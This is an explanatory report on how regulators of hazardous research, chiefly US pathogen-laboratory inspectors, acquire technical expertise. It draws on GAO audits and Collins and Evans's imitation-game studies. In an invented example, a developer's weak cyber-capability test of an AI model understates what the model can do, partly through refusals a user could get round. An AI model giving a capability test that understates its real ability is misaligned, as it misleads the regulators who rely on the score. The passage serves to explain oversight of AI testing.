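# Building in-house technical expertise in regulators of research hazards

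## Why regulators need practitioners' knowledge, and what it consists of

Governments regulate some kinds of research because the work can harm people who have no part in it. Dangers of this kind, which arise from studying or making something new, are called research hazards. For example, a laboratory may grow a virus that would spread if it got out, or a company may train an AI model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers. The agencies that oversee such work need staff who can tell when it is going wrong, but most people with that ability are doing the research themselves.

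In-house expertise is the expertise of an agency's own staff, as opposed to that of outside advisers or the organisations it regulates. Agencies acquire it mainly by training scientists as inspectors, stationing inspectors at regulated sites, hiring people from the regulated field, or borrowing them for a time. In each case they want practitioner-level knowledge, which is the understanding of hazardous work, including its unwritten parts, that people gain by doing the work or through long contact with those who do.

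### Where the rules run out

Research is harder to regulate by rule than standard equipment such as boilers, because its methods keep changing. Nobody can write down in advance the safe way to run an experiment that has never been run. Rules for research therefore tend to require a plan, some training and a set of records, but leave the substance of the plan to the laboratory. For example, the US Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories holding listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, requires each laboratory to write its own biological safety plan to suit the risk of the organisms it holds. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme jointly.

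In May 2015 the US Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had been sending out live anthrax bacteria. The shipments had gone on for 12 years and reached nearly 200 other laboratories, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nobody caught anthrax. The laboratory had meant to send dead bacteria, but its method of killing them did not always work.

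An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a laboratory has a written procedure for killing anthrax spores, that the staff have trained on it, and that someone signed the record each time. Spores can still survive when all of this is in order. People who have done the work, or spent years around it, would think to ask whether the dose kills everything in a thick suspension or only in a thin one, and whether a culture test on a small sample would catch a handful of survivors. Some of the experts GAO convened thought that the programme had put too little emphasis on verifying that laboratory procedures were safe and effective, and that this might have contributed to the accidental releases of 2014 and 2015. Programme officials answered that validating procedures was the laboratories' responsibility. New regulations in January 2017 added requirements on validating the methods that laboratories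 use to kill pathogens, but someone still has to judge whether a validation is adequate.

Tests of AI models raise a similar difficulty, because the score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model. In an invented example, the law requires a developer to test each new model's ability to break into computer systems and report the score, but does not specify how to run the test. The developer sets the model fifty tasks, allows one attempt at each, gives it no tools, and reports that it solved four. An inspector who knows only the rule sees a completed test and a low score. Someone who has run such tests would ask how the developer worded the instructions, why the model had no means of running code, and whether anyone read the transcripts to see why it failed. Perhaps it refused half the tasks because the developer had trained it to, which would be little evidence of what it could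 do for a user who got round the refusals. With more attempts and proper tools, the same model might solve thirty.

### Five elements of oversight, two of them in tension

GAO has a standard list of what effective oversight requires. It used the list in earlier reviews of nuclear safety and of oil and gas, fields in which accidents are rare and the damage from one can spread a long way, and then applied it to pathogen laboratories after discussing it with officials and outside experts. The GAO elements are these:

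- Independence: the overseer is structurally distinct and separate from the organisations it oversees.
- Ability to perform reviews: the overseer has the access and the working knowledge to check whether those organisations comply.
- Technical expertise: the overseer has enough staff with the expertise to make sound assessments of safety and security.
- Transparency: the overseer gives key information to the people whom the work most affects.
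- Enforcement authority: the overseer has clear and sufficient power to make organisations comply.

GAO judged that the Select Agent Program fell short to some degree on all five elements. Its assessment was qualitative and the list has no weights, so neither shows how to trade one element against another. This matters because independence and technical expertise can conflict. The people who know the work best usually learned it in the field, from colleagues they would now have to inspect, and some of them expect to go back.

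The structure of the Select Agent Program created this conflict. CDC and APHIS both own laboratories registered with the programme, so each agency was in part regulating itself. Senior officials saw an advantage in this, because CDC and APHIS scientists could explain unfamiliar techniques or equipment to inspectors. They also told GAO that they tried to limit their reliance on those scientists to avoid raising concerns about conflicts of interest. In 2012 the two agencies agreed that APHIS would lead all inspections of CDC-owned laboratories to protect independence, but CDC inspectors still took part because they knew the human pathogens.

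CDC and APHIS have since tightened the arrangement. According to GAO, under a joint procedure of December 2017, APHIS leads inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC leads inspections of APHIS's. This is a sensible rule about who signs the inspection report, but it does not produce inspectors who understand Ebola virus and have never worked with anyone who studies it.

GAO also defines independence narrowly, as organisational separation. An agency could be separate from every laboratory it inspects and still be staffed entirely by those laboratories' former employees. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions favour the interests of those it regulates over the public's, can happen through staff members' friendships and career hopes, which this definition doesn't cover.

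### Doing the work and talking the work

The conflict would ease if an agency could manage with people who understand hazardous work without having done it. Sociologists of science have long studied whether such people can exist. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge that work fluently. Interactional expertise does not require being able to do the work. In their view, everyone with contributory expertise also has interactional expertise, since specialists spend much of their lives talking to each other, so the people of interest are those who have interactional expertise alone.

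This rests on what Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the separation principle. A community needs both practice and language to build up its understanding of the world. A group of people who had never touched a detector, for example, could not have invented the language of detector physics. But an individual can acquire that understanding through immersion in the language alone. By "understanding", Collins and Evans mean what a conversation can test. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing bicycles, but on their account a person might learn to say everything a cyclist could say about riding, and to make technical judgements as good as a cyclist's.

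The idea came partly from Collins's fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as the collision of two stars. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do the calculations or help to build the apparatus, but in 2000 he got into an argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the large detectors needed, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique that sends laser light back into the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not, and the large detectors would need it, so Collins asked whether the new configuration could introduce sources of noise that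 the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it could, though he regarded such noise as a hard engineering problem and no threat to the principle.

An inspector's job consists largely of exchanges like that one. The person being inspected knows more, has a plausible account, and wants to get on with the work, and the inspector has to find the account's weak point. Collins found it without being a physicist, but he drew on the objections of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. Without a dissenter's help, he might not have known what to question.

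Book knowledge alone does not give a person this ability. When Collins annotated the transcript for publication, he stopped just before his question and invited readers to work out what he was about to ask. He told them that anyone who had followed the physics up to that point but could not supply the question had less interactional expertise than they felt they had. A clear explanation makes people feel they understand more than they do. An agency whose staff learn about a field from briefings therefore risks overestimating their expertise, even if the briefings are excellent.

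Regulators also cannot learn from the technical literature alone which researchers their peers take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a correlation between bursts of gamma rays and gravitational waves that he believed he had detected years before. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking people in the field what they thought of the paper and finding that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's credibility had sunk so low that his colleagues ignored it, though to an outsider it looked like a potential Nobel-prize-winning result. Collins calls the skill that outsiders lack domain-specific discrimination, the non-technical judgement that technical experts apply to one another. It comes from knowing people, and he thinks it takes years to develop.

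### The imitation games

To test whether fluent talk can match practical experience, the Cardiff group adapted the imitation game, the forerunner of the Turing test. A judge who belongs to some group questions two hidden people, a fellow member who answers naturally and an outsider who pretends to be a member, and tries to tell them apart. If the outsider has absorbed enough of the group's language, the judge should do no better than chance.

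Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, ran the imitation game with colour-blind people and with people who lack perfect pitch. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk of red and green, whereas most people without perfect pitch rarely hear those who have it discuss what it is like. The theory therefore predicts that the colour-blind will pass and that the others will not. The results matched this prediction. Judges could not distinguish people well socialised in a group's language from full members, but they could pick out those who were not. However, inspectors do not get the lifelong immersion that the colour-blind participants had.

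The physicist test was closer to an inspector's situation. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them in writing. Nine other physicists in the field then read the paired answers, knowing that Collins had written one answer in each pair. Seven said they could not tell which were his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news agency report from the time, gives the same figures.

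The result is striking, but only two judges gave a definite answer, and both would have picked Collins by chance one time in four. The conditions also helped him. Collins and Evans report that the organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones (such as who supervised their doctorate), and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. By then Collins had nearly a decade of deep immersion. He and Evans accept that most fieldworkers could not match this, and they do not require people to pass the game to count as having interactional expertise.

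Collins took a second test in 2015, which may be more useful to regulators than the first because it included comparison groups. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as those physicists, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several sets of markers graded all 72 answers in random order, giving each from one point ("does not know" the physics) to four ("knows" it), for a maximum total of 32. Collins reports the following average totals.

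| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 physicists in other specialisms | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew the work | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew the work | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 |

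The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues, but they rated the astronomers barely above the social scientists, even though the astronomers had doctorates in a neighbouring subject and offices in the same building. A credential shows that a person once mastered a subject, which may not be the one the job requires. An agency that advertises for "a microbiologist" or "a machine-learning engineer" therefore risks hiring someone without the specialist knowledge it needs.

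The less expert markers' results are more worrying. The social scientists with no link to the field gave everybody roughly the same mark. The two physicists from other specialisms did a little better on average, but only because one of them separated the real specialists from the rest; the other's marks were close to random. People without the relevant expertise could hardly tell who had it, so an agency that has none cannot easily make up the lack by hiring consultants, because it has no sound way of choosing between them. The sample was tiny, and the man who designed the exercise was also its main subject, but the pattern fits the ordinary experience of choosing a builder without knowing the trade.

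Other researchers have had less clear-cut results. In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to describe how they would cross a busy junction, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Three groups of judges then tried to tell the genuine descriptions from the imitations: 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who had little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists with an average of 13 years' experience teaching blind people to get about safely. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, the blind judges scored 0.94 for descriptions of crossing the road blind, the specialists 0.68 and the ordinary sighted judges 0.44.

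The specialists came in the middle, as the theory predicts, but their lead over people with no special contact was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). This gives some reason to doubt that daily professional contact turns an outsider into a near-insider, though the design put the specialists at a disadvantage because they could not ask their own questions and had to judge single written accounts. Another result fits poorly with the earlier work. Sighted judges identified blind people who were pretending to see at a rate better than chance, even though blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives.

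Philosophers have objected to the concept of interactional expertise. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins had stretched it so far that activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators all counted as the same kind of expert. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction fruitful but says its inventors state it inconsistently and with needless vagueness. Collins and Evans share some of this worry. They warn against an "interactional expertise lite", in which people invoke the term to justify a say in technical debates without first showing that they have the expertise. A regulator could misuse the term by describing its staff as interactional experts merely because they attend many meetings. The test Collins and Evans suggest for researchers would also suit an agency, which could ask what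 kind of question its staff could not answer and whether that gap undermines the judgements they have to make.

### What a pass leaves open

An inspector who could pass as a member of the field would show that she talks and reasons about technical matters as its members do, but not that they are right. The judges in an imitation game look for answers that a practitioner would give, so if the practitioners share a blind spot, a perfect imitator has it too. The anthrax shipments went on for 12 years in a laboratory full of contributory experts, and an inspector with exactly their understanding might have been just as satisfied with the killing procedure as they were.

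Judging risk also draws on abilities that the game does not test. Collins answered questions that a physicist had thought of, while an inspector has to notice for herself that there is something to ask. The game also banned mathematics, and estimating the chance of an accident depends on mathematical reasoning. Nor does the game test objectivity, which means basing findings on evidence without favour to the people inspected. An objective inspector who sees a problem will write it down even when she likes the people responsible and meets them every week. Interactional expertise may even make objectivity harder, since people who immerse themselves in a field to become fluent in it tend to make friends there. Collins says he came to like his physicists and their project.

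### What different inspections demand

How much of this knowledge an agency needs depends on what it is checking. An inspector needs neither contributory nor interactional expertise to check whether a laboratory door has a lock, only to know the rule and look. Senior APHIS officials told GAO that confirming such security measures was much easier than finding out whether a laboratory was carrying out its safety plan.

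Inspectors need some knowledge of biology to judge which security checks are worthwhile, even if they can do the checks without it. Programme inspectors spent a good deal of time counting vials of pathogen against the inventory. The experts at GAO's meeting thought this did little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a trace from a vial, grow more of it elsewhere, and leave the count unchanged.

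Much of what goes wrong in a containment laboratory is a matter of manual technique. For example, a worker who sweeps an arm too quickly out of a safety cabinet can disturb the curtain of air that keeps the organisms inside. An inspector needs at least interactional expertise to know which steps matter, recognise when a worker is reciting the manual, and ask about the shortcuts everyone takes on a busy day. She probably also needs hours of watching the work, because Collins and Evans's claims for interactional expertise cover only what conversation can test, and spotting a bad movement across a room is a different skill. It is harder still to judge whether the procedure would contain the organism even if everyone followed it perfectly. That requires contributory expertise, either on the inspector's team or available to it, since the answer may depend on an experiment that someone has to design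 or repeat.

Regulating AI requires contributory expertise more than the other cases do. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, through better instructions, added tools, repeated attempts or further training. A person with interactional expertise can tell from a developer's test report that the elicitation was weak. But they can only suspect that the model could do more, and the developer can reply that its engineers tried everything sensible. To settle the dispute, the agency has to run a better test and get a higher score, so it needs people who can build that test. Even they can establish only a minimum for what the model can do, because if they fail to get more out of it, the ability may be absent or they may not have found how to elicit it.

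### Four routes

Agencies need different kinds of knowledge, and each route to acquiring expertise supplies a different mix. Scientists who train as inspectors arrive with contributory expertise, which starts to go out of date when they leave the laboratory. Inspectors stationed on site build up interactional expertise through daily contact, as Collins did, and face the same pull towards the people around them. Recruits from the field and borrowed experts bring the most current practical knowledge and the closest ties to the field.

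The best-documented examples of two of these routes come from settings that differ from a regulated research laboratory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, keeps resident inspectors who work daily at power plants. These plants run established equipment for years, so the inspectors' experience shows more about how constant presence affects an inspector than about how to keep up with new science. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, has hired from AI companies. However, it has no legal power over them and, unlike an inspectorate, relies on their consent.

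| Route | Source of the knowledge | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | A scientist's earlier research, plus the agency's own courses | Knowledge goes out of date | Select Agent Program inspectors |
| Station on site | Daily contact with one site and its staff | Loss of objectivity | NRC resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Hire | Recent work in the regulated field | Capture through old ties or hopes of a job | AISI |
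| Borrow | Current work for a home employer | Divided loyalty, and knowledge that leaves with the person | Secondments, and company staff who carry out checks on a regulator's behalf |

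## Scientists employed as inspectors of pathogen laboratories

The Select Agent Program recruits people with advanced scientific degrees and teaches them to inspect. Many of CDC's inspectors have doctorates in microbiology or a related field, and many of APHIS's have doctorates in veterinary medicine. When GAO audited the programme in 2017, most of the laboratories it spoke to thought the inspectors knew enough to do the job. The main problems were that the programme had too few inspectors and gave them too little chance to keep learning after it hired them.

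### How the programme staffs its inspections

At the end of 2016 the programme had 276 registered laboratories, 238 with CDC and the rest with APHIS. A registration lasts up to three years. Inspectors visit before the programme grants or renews a registration, and its policy is to inspect at least once more in between. It aims to make yearly inspections of laboratories at the highest of the four biosafety levels, where people work with organisms such as Ebola virus. One or two inspectors may finish a simple laboratory in a day, while a large complex can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

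The inspectors work through checklists drawn from the regulations, a standard biosafety manual and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health. They read the laboratory's plans and training records, walk through the workspace and interview staff, then write a report. They also process laboratories' requests to change their registrations and answer questions about the rules. CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40% of their time. APHIS had no cap, and its inspectors said they generally spent 50% to 75% of their time travelling.

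GAO conducted its audit between July 2016 and October 2017. It read the programme's guidance, inspection data and internal reviews, and interviewed officials, inspectors and representatives of 18 registered laboratories. With the National Academy of Sciences, it also held a two-day meeting of 18 experts in fields from microbiology to airline safety. The laboratories were not a representative sample, and people may be guarded when discussing their own regulator. The audit also did not directly test inspectors' ability, for example by sending two teams to the same laboratory to see whether they found the same faults. The audit is good evidence about staffing and working conditions, but weaker evidence about how much the inspectors knew.

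In August 2017, 7 of CDC's 51 inspector posts were vacant. APHIS had only 11 posts, up from 7 in 2015. Officials said that even with the new recruits, the programme might struggle to keep up its inspections if it also had to respond to incidents like those of 2014 and 2015.

Heavy workloads were one of the main reasons inspection reports went out late. CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to process its reports in 2016, and about 27% missed the 30-day target. APHIS averaged 36 days in 2014 but took more than 100 for some reports. A laboratory that waits months for its report may also wait months to correct a fault. Approving changes to a laboratory's registration could take even longer, and one laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant because approval took over a year.

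Because of the shortage, APHIS also gave a security specialist the extra job of inspecting ventilation systems, which help to stop organisms escaping from a laboratory. Like the astronomers whom Collins tested on gravitational waves, the specialist was an expert in a different subject. APHIS hired a facilities specialist in August 2017, but an inspectorate of 11 has to cover animal disease, plant disease, engineering, decontamination and security, so a single departure can leave it with nobody who understands one of those subjects.

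### Qualified scientists, uneven inspections

Most of the laboratory representatives told GAO that inspections were thorough and the reports generally fair. But internal reviews by CDC in 2015 and APHIS in 2016 found that inspectors varied in their understanding of the regulations, their skill and their approach to inspections. Several laboratories complained that inspectors had imposed requirements that were in neither the regulations nor the checklists because the inspectors considered them best practice.

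A microbiologist with years of laboratory experience knows a good deal about safe practice and probably has firm views on how to do things, some of them habits from one laboratory. A doctorate doesn't teach which of those views the law supports. An inspector who confuses personal views with legal requirements may give sound advice, but the next inspector may contradict it, and the laboratory then has reason to treat both inspectors' advice as a matter of taste.

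CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a summary of the 2015 review, set out a remedy in which CDC would identify which checklist items inspectors could complete with a number and which needed judgement, then provide more specific instructions, more training and better coordination on the judgement items. This should make inspections more consistent. But detailed instructions produce agreement partly by leaving less to the inspector's judgement, and that judgement is the reason for hiring a scientist.

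Inspectors at CDC told GAO that they needed further training to keep up with advances in laboratory techniques and equipment. APHIS officials also listed decontamination and the engineering of laboratory buildings as training needs. Yet inspectors from both agencies said they could rarely attend outside conferences or courses, partly because of travel and workload. They also had to compete for training funds with CDC and APHIS scientists outside the programme, and scientists who were presenting their work had priority. Inspectors seldom had anything to present, since conferences are not a place for sharing inspection results.

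That is a reasonable way for a research institution to ration travel money, but it works badly for the inspectorate inside it. People hear at conferences which methods their colleagues have stopped trusting, and Collins built much of his fluency in physics by going to nearly all of them. Inspectors meet working scientists all the time and must hear some of the field's talk from them, but a researcher is likely to be more guarded with her inspector than with a colleague from another university, particularly about shortcuts.

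The third weakness concerned independence. Under the 2012 agreement APHIS led inspections of CDC's laboratories, but some APHIS inspectors told GAO that they did not always know enough to carry out every part of an inspection and sometimes depended on CDC inspectors. CDC could therefore end up judging part of its own laboratory in an inspection led by APHIS. An amendment of March 2015 gave CDC the lead at all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture, yet APHIS went on to lead at least three inspections of those laboratories that year, including one of its own. Officials said they had overlooked the amendment.

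APHIS's lack of expertise also made it less independent, although expertise and independence often conflict. If it had had enough inspectors who understood human pathogens, it could have inspected CDC without CDC's help. Switzerland dealt with a similar conflict of interest by permanently assigning another jurisdiction to inspect a laboratory that sat in the same hierarchy as its regulator. That solves the problem only if the other jurisdiction has inspectors who understand the laboratory's work.

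### Why locks are easier to check than technique

The experts at GAO's meeting generally agreed that the programme had put more effort into security than into biological safety. This is largely because Congress passed the first select agent law in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and expanded the programme after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Senior APHIS officials said that the programme had a mandate to focus on security and might lose sight of its goals if it moved too far towards safety. They also did not want to prescribe safety methods, because laboratories differ.

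Their last reason was that locks are easier to check than safe technique. A lock stays where it is, and every inspector will see the same thing. Inspectors can observe technique only while somebody is working, and most people work more carefully with an inspector in the room. There is also no fixed standard for technique. Each laboratory writes its own safety plan, so the inspector has to judge whether the plan is good enough and whether the staff follow it. A laboratory can dispute either judgement much more easily than a finding that a lock is missing.

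Inspectors therefore tend to spend their time on whatever they can settle with certainty. Some laboratory representatives described inspectors checking records to make sure that a nickname such as "Rob" matched a registered "Robert". But the recent high-profile incidents at registered laboratories had all involved safety, and the programme had received no reports of theft since reporting became compulsory in 2003. Strict security may have helped to prevent thefts, but inventory checks can have contributed little if, as the experts thought, a thief could take a sample without changing the count.

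This was also a poor use of the staff. Matching names and counting vials require only patience and a list to check against. A programme that has people with doctorates spend much of an inspection on these tasks is paying for practitioner-level knowledge it does not use.

### Three other ways to divide the work

GAO also looked at how other countries oversee pathogen laboratories. Its staff visited Britain and Canada and interviewed Dutch officials at a meeting in Switzerland. GAO relied largely on what those regulators said about themselves and did not compare accident rates, so the audit does not show which approach to oversight works best. It does show how much agencies differ in what they think their own staff need to know.

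In Great Britain the regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, an independent agency responsible for safety at work. One of its divisions specialises in explosives, chemicals and microbiological hazards. The agency became responsible for pathogen laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, and for laboratories handling animal pathogens after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory in 2007. It expects its inspectors to be experts in biological safety and in the regulations. They can consult outside expert committees on scientific questions, such as how a newly discovered pathogen behaves. France and Germany have similar committees.

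The British arrangement avoids several of the American problems. A separate body, the National Counter Terrorism Security Office, oversees security for the most sensitive pathogens, so the safety inspectors can concentrate on safety. They sample a laboratory's safety measures and check whether it could limit the damage if something went wrong, rather than counting vials at every visit. Officials said that the independence of the inspectors' agency let it define its own budget and staffing needs, whereas the American inspectors were competing with research scientists for a place on a course.

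The design also has limits. In July 2017 Britain had 434 registered high-containment laboratories, and the agency could not visit all of them every year, so it used risk to choose which laboratories below the highest containment level to inspect. A committee can answer only the questions it is asked, and an inspector who does not realise that a technique is new will not think to ask. Committee members who know the latest science presumably work in the field, or did until recently, so some of the conflict of interest would move to the committee.

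Canada relies more on the expertise of laboratory staff. Its Public Health Agency regulates thousands of pathogens, compared with 66 agents and toxins on the US list in 2017. No inspectorate could have specialists in all of them. Each laboratory's scientists and other staff must understand and manage the risks of their own equipment and procedures. Researchers doing certain kinds of work must also submit a plan for managing the risk. The inspector then verifies that they have taken appropriate steps to identify and address the risk.

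Canadian officials justified this on the grounds that laboratory workers are the people most at risk when safety lapses. That is a good argument where the danger is a worker catching the disease, but it is weaker where the harm falls on somebody else. Foot-and-mouth disease ruins farmers but rarely infects people, so its release poses little risk to the health of the laboratory's staff. Likewise, the US Department of Defense sent live anthrax to other laboratories, whose staff opened the parcels. Canadian inspectors also still need enough knowledge to judge which steps are appropriate, because otherwise they can confirm only that the laboratory has described some.

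In the Netherlands, regulators accredit a biosafety officer at each laboratory. They review the officer's credentials and offer a two-day course on the law, with case studies and examples of incidents. Officers usually start at the lower containment levels and need practical experience before moving up. Dutch officials valued having someone in the laboratory who could tell researchers what to do, since the regulator could not be there every day. The officer can also see how people normally work, which a visiting inspector rarely can.

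But the officer works for the laboratory, and may have to stop the work of colleagues or a superior after a serious finding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors also work on site daily, but they are government employees. The Dutch accreditation formally covers only genetically modified organisms, although laboratories often make the same person responsible for other organisms. It also lasts indefinitely, and officers need no further training as long as they are supervising such work. Officials told GAO that they would like to add updated courses.

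| Country | What the regulator keeps in-house | What it leaves outside | Where the design is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2017) | Scientists trained as inspectors, who check both safety and security | Validation of procedures, left to laboratories; help with unfamiliar techniques, from CDC and APHIS scientists | Too few inspectors, and reliance on colleagues whose agency may own the laboratory |
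| Great Britain | Inspectors expert in biological safety and the regulations | New science, to expert committees; security, to a separate office | Inspectors must recognise when to ask |
| Canada | The ability to verify that a laboratory has managed its risks | Detailed understanding of each hazard, to the laboratory's scientists | Those scientists may not bear the harm |
| Netherlands | Accreditation of biosafety officers | Daily supervision, to the officers | Officers oversee their own colleagues, and accreditation does not expire |

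Each of the three foreign regulators has reduced the scientific expertise its own staff need, but all still need some. Someone in the agency still has to choose the committee, assess the researcher's plan or review the officer's credentials. A regulator that kept only lawyers and administrators would be poorly equipped to do any of this, since markers from outside the field in Collins's test could hardly tell specialists from other people.

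### What changed after the audit

GAO recommended that CDC and APHIS draw up a joint workforce plan covering the staff and training needs of the whole programme. Both agencies agreed, and GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented. The programme assessed its training needs in December 2017, and by September 2020 it had developed 12 joint courses for new inspectors and 6 for experienced ones. APHIS carried out a joint workforce assessment, mainly for inspections. Since 2019 the programme has used a new information system, eFSAP, to identify staff shortages and reassign staff.

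These are real improvements, particularly for APHIS, which had largely depended on CDC for training. But GAO closes a recommendation when the agencies have done what it asked, or something close to it, which does not show that inspectors now know the regulations better, agree with one another more often, or attend conferences.

The programme's response to another recommendation shows the limits of such a closure. GAO had asked it to identify the riskiest laboratory activities and focus inspections on them. The programme now gives each laboratory two scores, one based on its size, the agents it holds and similar facts from its registration form, and the other on past violations. The scores help the programme decide which laboratories to visit, but they give little help in deciding which procedures an inspector should watch there. The violations score also depends on what earlier inspectors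 noticed, so a laboratory will score better than it deserves if they overlooked a bad technique.

Reporting has become much faster. According to the Federal Select Agent Program (2024), the programme issued 208 final inspection reports in 2023, all within its target of 30 business days, and took 19 days on average. It also met the target for every report in 2022 and 2024. In 2025 it issued 164 reports, 88% of them on time, and the average was again 19 days. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were late because a lapse in appropriations limited the programme's staffing and operations between 1 October and 12 November, and the other missed the target by a day.

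Timeliness doesn't measure expertise, because an inspector who misses a fault can finish her report sooner than one who finds it and has to establish how serious it is. The dates also suggest that something other than the joint courses made reports more timely. CDC issued at least 95% of its reports on time in every year from 2017 to 2024, and APHIS did so from 2019 to 2024, so both agencies had largely solved the problem of late reports before the courses were ready in 2020.

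The Federal Select Agent Program's counts of urgent findings are also hard to interpret. When inspectors discover a violation that needs immediate action, they can send the laboratory a notice within ten days, ahead of the full report. The programme sent one such notice in 2023 and two in 2025. These low counts could mean that registered laboratories are very safe or that inspectors are missing violations.

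Better measures would not be hard to devise. The programme could have two teams independently inspect the same sample of laboratories, then compare their findings. After each accidental release, it could check whether the last inspection covered the procedure that failed and what the inspector concluded. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, a list of the programme's publications, includes annual summaries of timeliness since 2015 but no comparable series on inspectors' skill or consistency.

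### Proposals for a new American body

Several groups now want to change who inspects pathogen laboratories in the United States. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2026 that no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Select Agent Program. The rest is left to a patchwork of federal guidance and industry self-governance (Legis1, 2026). In May 2025, an executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise the policy on research that others could misuse. More than a year later, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so.

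Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) recommends an independent agency, separate from every department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also wants an independent agency, and adds that it should partner with the private sector to keep up with new challenges.

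Full separation would remove the conflict that arises when CDC and APHIS regulate their own laboratories. But inspectors would no longer have CDC's scientists in the same organisation to consult about unfamiliar techniques. A new agency would have to replace that help with its own specialists, outside committees as in Britain, or partnerships like those NTI proposes. Such partnerships could provide current knowledge, but they would also bring the agency closer to the companies whose work it might regulate.

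Congress has a more cautious bill before it, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would also have the government assess its existing biosecurity powers, plan how to streamline oversight and fill the gaps, and start carrying out the plan within current law. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcome it as a practical first step. The bill defers the question of who would staff a reformed system.

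The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to review proposed federal funding for research, including experiments that might make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate without amendment, according to the version the Senate published on 17 September 2025.

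The Board would have nine members: an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. All except the director would have to come from outside government. Nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could join. No more than four members at a time could have worked, as employees or subcontractors, for a group of bodies that includes the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Members could keep outside jobs, on terms set by the Director of the Office of Government Ethics.

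These rules guard mainly against loyalty to the federal agencies that fund or conduct research. They would also bar federal inspectors from joining for three years after they leave the Select Agent Program, even though few people see more laboratories firsthand. A virologist whose field depends on the grants under review could join immediately and keep her university job.

The U.S. Senate bill addresses that second risk by requiring members to disclose any past or present part in high-risk research. The bill treats such work as a potential conflict of interest, which the ethics director would examine case by case. If the director found a real conflict, the Board would have to manage it, for instance by keeping the member out of the relevant decisions or removing the member. This is more flexible than a ban and allows people with contributory expertise to serve. However, the member most likely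 to be kept out of a decision about bird flu, for example, is the one who has worked on it. Five scientists cannot cover all of the life sciences, so the others might have to judge the proposal without anyone who had done that kind of experiment.

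## Inspectors stationed on site by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A Select Agent inspector visits a laboratory for a few days and may not return for a year or more. The NRC once inspected nuclear power plants in much the same way, sending inspectors from five regional offices. They spent only about 25% of their time at the plants, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). Since 1978 the NRC has also kept resident inspectors at the plants. Residents get to know one plant and its staff far better than a visitor could, and the agency has revised its view several times on how long they can safely stay there.

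### From visiting to staying

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tried the idea on a small scale first. In June 1974 it began a trial that placed two inspectors at or near reactor sites. The trial ran until October 1976, and the staff concluded that inspectors used their time better this way. A study of April 1977 then compared five arrangements:

- inspectors based in regional offices, as before
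- inspectors living near the site
- inspectors working full time on the site
- an inspector on the site 24 hours a day
- an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day

The study compared the options on such points as inspectors' competence, flexibility and objectivity, and recommended the full-time post on site. Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director for operations, gives this history in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, a paper for the agency's commissioners. He doesn't say how much cost influenced the recommendation, but continuous cover would have been far more expensive, because filling one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks.

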